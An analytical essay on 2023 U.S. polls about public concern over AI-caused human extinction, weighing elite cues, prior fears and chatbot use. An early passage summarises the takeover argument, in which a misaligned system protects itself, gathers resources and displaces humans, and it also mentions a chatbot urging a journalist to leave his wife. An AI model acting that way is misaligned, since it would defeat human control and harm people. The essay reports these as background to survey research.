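# Public concern about human extinction from AI in the 2023 polls, and whether it followed elite opinion

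## What happened in 2023, and what are the three explanations of public concern?

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that AI systems, or people using them, caused the death of every human. In 2023, several American pollsters asked the public about this possibility, and between two-fifths and three-quarters of respondents expressed concern, depending on the poll. In the same months, scientists, company heads and newspapers were warning of the danger. People may have adopted their concern from those warnings, already held it for years, or developed it by watching what the new chatbots could do. All three explanations could be partly true.

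Researchers who take extinction seriously worry that people could turn very capable AI into a weapon or lose control of it (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, lays out the usual case that losing control could lead to extinction.

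## What happened in 2023, and what are the three explanations of public concern?

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) would be the death of every human being, caused by AI systems or by people using them. In 2023 several American pollsters asked the public about this risk, and between two-fifths and three-quarters of respondents expressed concern, depending on the poll. In the same months, scientists, company heads and newspapers were warning of the danger. People may have become concerned because of those warnings, they may have been concerned for years, or they may have become concerned after seeing what the new chatbots could do.

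Researchers who take extinction seriously worry that people could turn very capable AI into a weapon or lose control of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, sets out the usual argument for how losing control could lead to extinction. In this argument, developers build a system far more capable than any human, with goals that do not match human welfare. Such a system tends to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Most of the goals it might have leave no place for people, so it displaces them.

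Experts disagree widely about the odds. Axios lists estimates from 99.99% (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy) down to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (the AI researcher Yann LeCun). Some people giving numbers mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The San Francisco company OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free "research preview" and listed its faults, including plausible but wrong answers. By January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023), writing for the University of California. In February a Microsoft chatbot told a technology journalist to leave his wife, and newspapers around the world reported it.

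OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The previous model had scored around the bottom tenth.

The Future of Life Institute then published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter does not use the word "extinction". It is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that Bengio,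 the institute's founder and one of the most cited computer scientists alive, co-signed it with hundreds of others on 29 March. A pollster interviewing people between those dates may have reached very few who had heard of the letter.

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he warned mostly about fake images and text, misuse by "bad actors" and lost jobs. He also said that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, and that scientists should not expand AI further until they knew whether they could control it. By then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (2023), warning about AI had become popular among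 figures as different as Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former statesman Henry Kissinger.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record, shows that the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out an earlier line in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. When pressed, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Anyone following the exchange would have heard the head of the leading AI company express alarm, but the only mention of humanity's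 survival was the line Blumenthal read out.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement declaring that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the leaders of Meta. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he released the statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

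Public opinion also influenced elite statements. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, and presents the statement as affirming "growing public sentiment". The figure matches a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, which Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* dates to 16 May, though the threat in that poll was to the future of civilization. The statement came out two weeks later, so it could not have influenced those respondents.

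### The terms

Political scientists use "elite" to mean a person or organization whose public statements reach many people and carry weight, such as a politician, a scientist like Hinton, a company head, or a major news outlet like the *New York Times*. An elite cue is a public signal of an elite's position, which people can adopt without working through the issue themselves. A newspaper reader who learns that Hinton left Google to warn about AI has received an elite cue, and can act on it without knowing how a neural network learns.

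Salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds without prompting, is easy to confuse with concern. Asking people whether they worry that AI could end the human race prompts them to consider it, so even if a very high share say yes, they may not have thought about it all year.

A probability sample is drawn at random from the population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. In practice, pollsters know the chance of selecting an address or telephone number, but not who will agree to take part. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who take online surveys. After a survey, the pollster weights their answers, counting some people more than others, so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and education.

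Weighting corrects only part of the error in opt-in samples. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three probability panels and three opt-in samples against 28 measures with known answers, mostly from government surveys. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Some opt-in errors were far larger, such as a 16-point overstatement of the share of adults receiving food stamps. None of the measures was an opinion about AI, so these error rates do not apply directly to AI polls, but they give a fair idea of how much to trust an opt-in percentage.

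The margin of error is the range around a poll's figure within which the answer would probably fall if the pollster had interviewed everybody. At the usual 95% level of confidence, for a simple random sample of n people of whom a share p give some answer, it is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin of sampling error is about 3 points either way. For a subgroup of 200 it is 6.9 points, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). Changes between polls and gaps between groups are harder to establish than levels, because both figures being compared are uncertain. The margin on the difference is about 4.4 points between two separate polls of 1,000, and nearly 8 points between 200 chatbot users and 800 non-users in the same poll.

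These margins cover only chance variation in who is sampled. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) puts the real error at about double the stated margin once misunderstood questions and refusals to answer are included. AAPOR says that, strictly speaking, the margin does not apply to opt-in panels. Pollsters who use these panels often report a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same but rests on assumptions that may be difficult to check. An opt-in panel can still be useful for spotting change. If it overstates concern by 6 points in both January and June, the errors cancel when the two polls are compared. That requires the same question, the same panel and similar volunteers both times.

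### Three explanations and what each predicts

The first explanation is that people followed elites. If so, concern should have been lower before the warnings than after them, and the rise should be concentrated among people who heard them. Reason noted at the time that the spring polls came after public figures had called for restrictions. Cue-taking (forming or changing an opinion because of an elite cue) would produce that order, but the order is weak evidence because much else had happened by then.

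The content of the warnings helps predict when concern about extinction should have risen. From late March, the public heard that AI was dangerous, but mostly in terms of fakes, jobs and a vaguer loss of control. It was only on 30 May that a large group of famous people warned of "extinction" in one short sentence. If people were picking up that specific idea from that group, concern about extinction should have risen most in June. If they absorbed a general sense of alarm, it could have risen in April. Either way, the rise might not have lasted. Opinion can shift after a dramatic event, particularly when people are first learning about a topic, but Pew Research Center warns that such shifts are sometimes short-lived and that only polls taken weeks or months later can show which ones lasted.

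The second explanation is that the public was already concerned before pollsters asked in 2023. If so, earlier polls should show similar figures. One reason to expect this is that films such as *The Terminator* had been showing people murderous machines for decades. The economist Robin Hanson also told *Reason* that people grow much more afraid whenever a technology threatens to change society fundamentally, as nuclear energy and genetic engineering did. The warnings of 2023 could still have made the issue more salient. Someone might have given the same worried answer in 2018 and 2023 but raised the subject unprompted only in 2023.

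However, the "similar figures" must come from polls that asked similar questions. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey literature, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when. An old poll about robots taking over and a new one about human extinction could differ by 20 points even if nobody had changed their mind.

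The third explanation is that people reacted to the chatbots themselves. If so, concern should have started rising after November 2022, before the letters appeared, and users should differ from non-users. That difference could go either way, since a user might be frightened when a chatbot writes a passable legal argument or reassured when it invents a court case. At the May hearing, Senator Josh Hawley leaned towards the chatbots as the cause of at least the public's attention. He said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

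The period from 30 November 2022 to the last days of March 2023 allows a fairly clean test, because chatbots were available to the public but the big collective warnings had not begun. A rise in concern during those four months would favour the chatbot explanation. If concern began rising only in April, that would favour the elite explanation, though less decisively than it seems, because GPT-4 was released only 15 days before Bengio and the others signed the pause letter.

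A single poll cannot show which of the three explanations is right. A finding that 60% of Americans were concerned in May 2023 fits all three equally well, because it doesn't show how concerned they were before. Pollsters can also ask who has heard the warnings and who has used a chatbot. That helps somewhat, but people sort themselves into these groups. Those who follow technology news or try new programs early probably already differed from their neighbours in age, schooling and worries. Repeated polls with fixed wording would be better, but Dreksler and colleagues count the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field, even though their review draws on a database of some 1,800 survey questions about AI from 218 studies. Experiments avoid the sorting problem because researchers choose at random who sees a warning. They can show that a warning is able to change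 minds, but not whether the warnings of 2023 did.

The explanations also overlap. The signatories of the pause letter took GPT-4 as their threshold, and Hinton spoke out after recent progress had overturned his own forecast, so chatbots may have alarmed the public by first alarming the experts. People raised on films about killer machines need less persuading when a Turing Award winner says something similar. Many people also learned what a chatbot was from the news. Nearly everyone who knew about the Microsoft chatbot and the journalist's marriage had read about it, so their unease was both a reaction to a chatbot and an effect of news coverage. This overlap particularly weakens the comparison of users with non-users. If chatbots frightened people mainly through the news, non-users could be just as concerned as users, and finding no gap between them would not rule out chatbots as a cause.

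## What did the 2023 polls find?

### The spring polls

The largest of the 2023 polls took place on 3 April, five days after hundreds of people signed the pause letter. YouGov, which surveys a panel of online volunteers, asked 20,810 American adults "how concerned, if at all," they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned, 17% not concerned at all and 13% unsure.

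In total, 46% were concerned and 40% were not. Respondents could hardly have taken YouGov's extinction question to be about lost jobs or fake videos, but it doesn't specify how likely extinction is or when it might happen. Someone who puts the odds at one in a thousand might reasonably answer "somewhat concerned" and be counted the same as someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely.

The respondents were volunteers, so the 0.7-point margin of error for a random sample of this size doesn't apply. Pew's average error for opt-in samples, nearly 6 points, is a better guide to how far off the 46% might be. YouGov did get 46% again about a week later from a separate sample of 1,000.

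Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) surveyed 2,203 adults online between 3 and 6 April. In it, 61% answered that existing AI tools could "definitely" (23%) or "probably" (38%) pose an existential threat to humans. This is 15 points above YouGov's figure from the same week, although a threat from tools that already exist is in one way the stronger claim. The questionnaire may explain some of the gap. Respondents saw an elite cue just before the question, in an introduction saying that high-profile people in the industry, "including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak", wanted a pause until the risks were manageable. They also couldn't answer that they didn't know, an option that 15% chose on a later question about AI matching human abilities. Everyone saw the same introduction, so there is no way to tell how much the two famous names affected the answers.

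The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which the Center for AI Safety later cited to support its statement, surveyed 4,415 adults online from 9 to 15 May. It began after Hinton left Google and ended the day before Altman testified. According to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), 61% believed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, with a credibility interval of plus or minus 2 percentage points. Belief that AI poses risks was 70% among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and 60% among Joe Biden's voters.

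The question behind the 61% figure was broader than extinction, although the result is often read as being about extinction. According to Ipsos' summary, which appears in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a research group's list of polls updated through 2023, respondents were judging whether the uncontrollable effects of AI could be "so harmful that it would risk humankind's future". A lasting collapse of civilization would fit that description, and so might permanent rule by machines. Reuters switched between "civilisation", "humanity" and "humankind" in reporting the result, and the headline of Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) went further. The article itself described "a whiff of moral panic" in the public mood and a strong risk of bad laws.

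All three of these polls were online, but telephone polls also found majorities uneasy about AI. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,819 people by phone in May and found that 54% thought AI poses a danger to humanity, while 31% thought it would benefit humanity, according to AI Impacts. Monmouth University's phone poll in January found 55% worried about an existential threat. The questions differ too much for these figures to confirm the online results, but they make it less likely that the concern comes only from internet volunteers.

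### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The highest figures of the year came from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that Daniel Colson launched in August 2023. According to its launch press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the Institute's core mission was "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". It meant to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to use the results to press lawmakers for rules against catastrophic risks, so it benefits from high numbers. The Institute hired YouGov to carry out the survey and published the full results, which lets outsiders check its claims, but it decided what to ask and which answers to put in the headline.

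YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July, with a stated margin of error of 3.3 points. It asked how concerned they were about AI threatening the existence of the human race. In the overall results, which AI Impacts lists, 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. The Institute, however, announced that 76% believed AI might one day threaten humanity's survival, with Republicans (78%) and Democrats (75%) almost level. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* repeated the claim in nearly the same words.

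The 76% is hard to compare with YouGov's 46% from April because the two polls offered different answer options. A mild sceptic could choose "not very concerned" in April, but in July had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all", and "somewhat" counted towards the 76%. The 30-point difference is therefore poor evidence that concern rose between April and July.

In the Institute's poll, 70% agreed with the CAIS statement and 11% disagreed. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), which surveyed 2,000 adult citizens on 1–5 June, found only 55% agreement and 18% disagreement. The research group Rethink Priorities found 59% agreement at about the same time. The 15-point gap between the two YouGov samples is too wide to be due to chance. The Institute's July sample consisted of voters, and the questionnaire gave them short arguments at several points. Either difference could have raised agreement. Opinion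 may also have changed in the six weeks between the polls.

Two other results from July have been reported in conflicting versions. For the share who believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, the launch release gives 83% in its opening lines and 86% further down. The toplines support 86%, since 28% thought such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. No combination of the answers comes to 83%, but the AI Policy Institute still had that figure on its website in November 2026.

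Support for slowing AI down is sometimes given as 72% and sometimes as 82%. Both numbers are right, but they come from different questions. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) gives the wording of each. Asked about "the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", 72% wanted to slow it down and 12% wanted it to go faster. After reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". The launch release paired the 72% from the first question with the 8% from the second, which made opposition to slowing down look weaker than it was. DailyAI, a technology news site, copied the mismatched pair. Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported 82% and 8%, which come from the same question, though going "slowly and deliberately"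 is milder than slowing down. Only 49% of the same voters supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research, with 25% against.

For the Institute's second poll, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September, this time mostly about policy, with a stated margin of error of 3.2 points. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 71% thought the potential risks of AI outweigh its benefits and that the country should err on the side of caution, while 29% worried that too much caution would deprive people of those benefits. AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 46% preferred dealing with powerful unknown threats and 22% preferred dealing with weaker known ones, which suggests that voters did not see the more speculative dangers as a distraction. Neither release has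 a new figure for concern about human extinction, so the two polls cannot show whether that concern changed over the summer.

| Poll | Dates (2023) | Sample and method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 adults, online | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 46% concerned, 40% not, 13% unsure |
| Morning Consult | 3–6 April | 2,203 adults, online | Whether existing AI tools could pose an existential threat to humans | 61% yes, 40% no |
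| Reuters/Ipsos | 9–15 May | 4,415 adults, online | Whether uncontrollable effects of AI could risk humankind's future | 61% agree, 22% disagree, 17% unsure |
| Quinnipiac University | May | 1,819 people, phone | Whether AI poses a danger to humanity or will benefit it | 54% danger, 31% benefit |
| YouGov | 1–5 June | 2,000 adult citizens, online | Agreement with the CAIS statement | 55% agree, 18% disagree |
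| AI Policy Institute, by YouGov | 18–21 July | 1,001 voters, online | Concern about a threat to the human race's existence | 76% at least somewhat concerned, 18% not at all |
| Same poll | 18–21 July | Same voters | Agreement with the CAIS statement | 70% agree, 11% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, by YouGov | 2–6 September | 1,118 voters, online | Caution about AI's risks, or avoiding too much caution | 71% caution, 29% avoiding too much |

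Large international surveys from 2023 asked about milder matters than extinction. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, surveyed Europeans and Americans early in the year. GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports that large majorities in both groups agreed that AI requires careful management (91% in the United States), but people can agree with that without fearing extinction. Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* covered 31 countries, and on average 51% of respondents said they knew which types of products and services use AI. The United States tied with Belgium and New Zealand for the lowest share, at 35%. Indonesia had the highest, at 76%, though its sample was more urban, educated or affluent than its population. Many of the Americans who gave pollsters an opinion about AI and human survival were, by their own account, unsure where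 they encountered AI in daily life.

### How campaigners used the results

Campaigners immediately used the polls to call for action. When the Reuters/Ipsos poll came out, Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, told Reuters that his side had "the benefit of public perception that is consistent with the need to take action". Colson's launch release named senators and representatives who were working on AI proposals and warned that lawmakers who failed to act risked being "out of touch with Americans". News reports did not always make clear that the poll's sponsor was an advocacy group. The Hill described Colson's institute as a think tank that measured public opinion and provided policy expertise, though by 2024 TIME was reporting that the group advocates "a more cautious path".

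The Institute admitted, as a weakness in its case, that AI was less salient as a political issue than other topics. AI Impacts put the share of people who considered AI the most important political issue at below 1%. People have continued to express serious concern about AI while giving it low political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

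### A gap between the public and elites?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the July results interesting because they appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) quotes him, though it wrongly calls him Anthropic's chief executive, and gives examples of elite opinion. Altman had said that people in liberal democracies were better off cheering on OpenAI's success. Brad Smith of Microsoft had argued that a pause might let China take the lead, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had said that those who did not adapt to AI would be left behind.

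A real gap of this kind would be evidence against cue-taking, because people who follow elites should end up with opinions close to those of the elites they hear from. If voters heard company heads urging speed and still preferred slowing down by 72% to 12%, they presumably got their view elsewhere, perhaps from older fears or from the chatbots.

But Altman had also signed the CAIS statement, as had the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Clark's own company. The 70% of voters who endorsed that sentence in July were agreeing with them. The AI Policy Institute has since cited this agreement, claiming on its website that AI leaders are "unanimously sounding the alarm", although Meta is absent from the list and LeCun is openly sceptical. The July poll is therefore much more consistent with a gap over how fast to develop AI than with a gap over whether AI is dangerous. Agreement about the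 danger could even lead to disagreement about speed, since a voter who believed Hinton and Bengio had good reason to want the companies to slow down, whatever Altman said about cheering them on.

Elites also disagreed among themselves, sometimes within one news story. The Reuters article in which Klein welcomed the public's worry also quoted Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google's research lab Google X, who called the concerns "very legitimate" but thought people were losing sight of what AI was for. A reader could have taken a cue from either man. Clark's comparison is also uneven, because the July poll measured only voters' opinions, while the evidence for elite opinion is what a handful of prominent people had said in public.

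Voters could have taken cues from technology executives even though, in July, 82% did not trust them to regulate themselves. In September, the AI Policy Institute asked about companies that call for strict safety controls on AI, and 68% believed that those companies were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% attributed the calls to self-interest. Many voters seem to have been willing to believe an AI company when it asked for strict controls, even though they would not trust it to regulate itself.

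## How much did the answers depend on the question?

### A second poll with the questions rearranged

The 46% in YouGov's large poll of 3 April came from the last of three questions. Respondents had already judged how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, read that technology leaders wanted a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and given their view of the pause. Reading that phrase could have led them to express more concern in the last question. After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April to check whether the questionnaire had skewed the result.

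This time the pause question came after the questions about extinction, and the one about AI overtaking human intelligence had been removed. Respondents first said how likely they thought humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how concerned they were about it, whatever the cause. They then considered AI alongside eight other possible causes. Those who answered that AI could not possibly end the human race skipped the question about how concerned they were that it would.

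Again, 46% were concerned, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 10% thought extinction impossible. A sample of 1,000 could easily miss an effect of two or three points, and because YouGov made all the changes at once, some may have raised concern while others lowered it. Even so, the pause question is unlikely to have produced most of the concern in the first poll.

At 46%, AI came fifth of the nine causes listed, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). It was ahead of an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a worldwide inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). One respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. That a quarter of adults said they were concerned about aliens wiping out humanity suggests that "somewhat concerned" can reflect fairly little worry.

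The general question, which came before any cause had been mentioned, produced an odd result. Only 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all. But if AI ends the human race, the human race has ended, so anyone concerned about the specific event ought to be concerned about the general one. In terms of probability,

P(AI ends the human race) ≤ P(anything ends the human race).

The gap between 46% and 43% is small, but the gap for nuclear weapons is 23 points. Only 17% of respondents were unconcerned about every cause on the list, so 83% were concerned about at least one, nearly twice the share who had expressed concern about extinction in general.

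YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than the broader event that contains it. But concern is not quite the same as probability, so some of these people may have made no logical mistake and simply been telling the pollster what they thought of nuclear weapons. Either way, naming a cause brought out concern that the general question had not, and some of the 46% presumably expressed concern because the pollster mentioned AI.

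Surveys that let people name their own causes suggest the same thing. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% named AI, compared with about 17% when YouGov had offered it on a list. A similar exercise with Americans had found about 7%. Perhaps some people only think of AI when they see it on a list, or have already thought of it but feel it would look silly to write down.

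### Likelihood, daily worry and rank

People who say they are "concerned about the possibility" of extinction might mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. Concern and perceived likelihood differed in the April answers, where 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about one. Rethink Priorities tried to separate the meanings in a poll later that month. It recruited 2,523 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed its attention checks. It then used a statistical model of how answers varied with age, education, party and other characteristics to estimate the views of the whole adult population.

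| Question (April 2023) | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| Likelihood that AI will end the human race, with no time limit (YouGov) | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects (Rethink Priorities) | A fair amount or more | 28% |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
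| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | Moderately likely or more | 9% |
| Single most likely cause of extinction (Rethink Priorities) | AI | 4% |

The time limit probably explains much of the drop from 44% to 22% and then to 9%. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction in 500 years would be counted only in the 44%. The answer labels also differed, and "somewhat likely" may be easier to choose than "moderately likely".

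Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause, while 42% picked nuclear war and 8% a pandemic. The AI figure is the lowest in the table partly because respondents could choose only one cause, so it leaves out anyone who ranked AI a close second to nuclear war. A person could be somewhat concerned about AI, put the odds at one in twenty, fear nuclear war more and rarely think about any of it. That person would be counted in the top row of the table but might not be counted in any other.

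Most people (72%) worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, even though the question covered every kind of harm from it, to themselves or to society. The other 28% worried more, but as far as Rethink Priorities could tell, they were not chiefly thinking of extinction. Worry was linked more closely to expecting AI to do net harm than to expecting it to cause extinction. The researchers suggest this may be because losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction.

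The pollsters also considered whether people were hiding their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. They asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, on the theory that people will attribute to others opinions they don't want to admit holding. The median guess was 13%, somewhat above the 9% who held the view themselves. The gap might indicate a little concealment, or merely that people are bad at guessing what others think.

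Describing AI differently could change the answers even more than setting a time limit. In January 2023, the Monmouth University Poll (2023) found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48%. Monmouth's interviewers described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which may well have brought hostile machines to mind. They also offered "about equal amounts of harm and good" as one of three answers, and 46% chose it, whereas the later poll offered finer gradations on either side of the middle. The three months of news between the polls are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in optimism on their own.

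### Three averages from one set of answers

On 2–3 June, just after the CAIS statement came out, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 2,407 adults to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15%, and the mean was 26%.

Twenty invented respondents are enough to produce all three figures.

| Chance of extinction | People giving this answer | Contribution to the total |
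|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 2 | 20 |
| 15% | 2 | 30 |
| 30% | 3 | 90 |
| 50% | 3 | 150 |
| 75% | 3 | 225 |
| All | 20 | 520 |

The most common answer is 1%, given by five of the 20 people. Ranked from lowest to highest, the tenth and eleventh answers are both 15%, so the median is 15%. The mean is 520 ÷ 20 = 26%. The three people who answered 75% account for over two-fifths of that 520. If all three had answered 100%, the mean would be almost 30%, but the median and the most common answer would not change.

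From the same data, a campaigner could report that Americans put the chance of extinction at 26% on average, and a sceptic could report that the most common answer was 1%. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution. It also warns that people may not grasp what the percentage they give implies, and that some who answer 50% may mean only that they have no idea. Still, only 13% ruled extinction out by answering zero, close to the 10% who had called extinction by AI impossible in April.

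### Why people disagreed with the CAIS statement

In the same June poll, Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against. The statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, so a person can accept that AI might be deadly and still object to the comparison. Neither agreement nor disagreement is therefore a very good measure of what people believe about extinction.

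For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited another 1,101 people and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, which could overlap. The most common theme, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more, often climate change, pandemics or nuclear war, the last two of which the statement itself names. Some denied that AI would cause extinction (23.4%) or thought that it was not a threat yet (21.6%). One of these people said that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation, and another said that 39 years had passed since they wrote a research paper about how AI would destroy humanity.

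Smaller groups said that people would always control AI (8.8%), pointed to its benefits (8.8%) or thought it couldn't do such harm (5%), usually because it has no feelings or consciousness. Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Among those who disagreed, fewer than a quarter explicitly rejected the possibility of extinction. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted only what people wrote, and someone who complains that nuclear war is a bigger problem may also think that AI is no problem. The sample was also unweighted, and people's stated reasons can be rationalizations. Still, the June figures are a poor measure of how many Americans thought AI could not wipe them out (26% disagreed) or how many were frightened (59% agreed). Those who agreed mostly restated that AI was risky, and the researchers did not formally analyse their comments.

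### Answers with no opinion behind them

All of this assumes that respondents had an opinion to report. Some probably gave a non-attitude, an answer made up on the spot without any prior opinion. People who have never considered whether AI could end humanity will seldom admit it to a pollster. It is easier to choose "somewhat concerned" based on a film, a headline or a phrase in the previous question. Rethink Priorities cautioned that its own questions might be eliciting "pseudo-opinions" on a subject new to most respondents.

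A steady total does not rule out non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion. Suppose 1,000 people have no view of AI and each answers at random, with a 46% chance of choosing "concerned". If they do the same a week later, the poll will show about 46% both times, although roughly half of them will have switched sides. Interviewing the same people twice would reveal these switches. YouGov's two April polls used separate samples, so they show that the total was stable but not whether individuals' answers were.

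The direction of agreement bias is more predictable. Pollsters have long known that people who have no opinion or find a question confusing tend to answer "agree", as Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) explains. The polls on the CAIS statement were open to this bias, and so was the Reuters/Ipsos question about humankind's future. In June Rethink Priorities randomized whether the answers ran from agreement to disagreement or the other way, which guards against people picking whichever answer comes first but not against a general tendency to agree. To guard against that tendency, a pollster would have to give half the sample a statement with the opposite meaning. YouGov's extinction question is less open to the bias because its answers range from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all", so it doesn't ask people to agree with a statement.

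Careless answers are a particular problem on opt-in panels, where people earn money or rewards for finishing surveys and some click through as fast as they can. In 2022 Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those who gave their age as under 30 said yes, though the true share is close to zero. People who click "yes" to everything have little effect on a figure near 50%, but they can make a rare opinion look several times more common than it is. In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed with the statement that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same statement to a probability sample, 3% of that age group agreed. According to Good Authority, a political science site, the original result came from YouGov's panel, which was also the source of the 46%.

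### Were older or younger people more worried?

These sources of error matter most when two polls contradict each other, as they do on age. In YouGov's second April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In January, the Monmouth University Poll had found 46% worried among people aged 18 to 34, 55% among those aged 35 to 54, and 61% among those 55 and over. Monmouth's pollsters wrote that concern "decreases with age", although the figures in the same sentence show it increasing, presumably because they were reading from the oldest group to the youngest.

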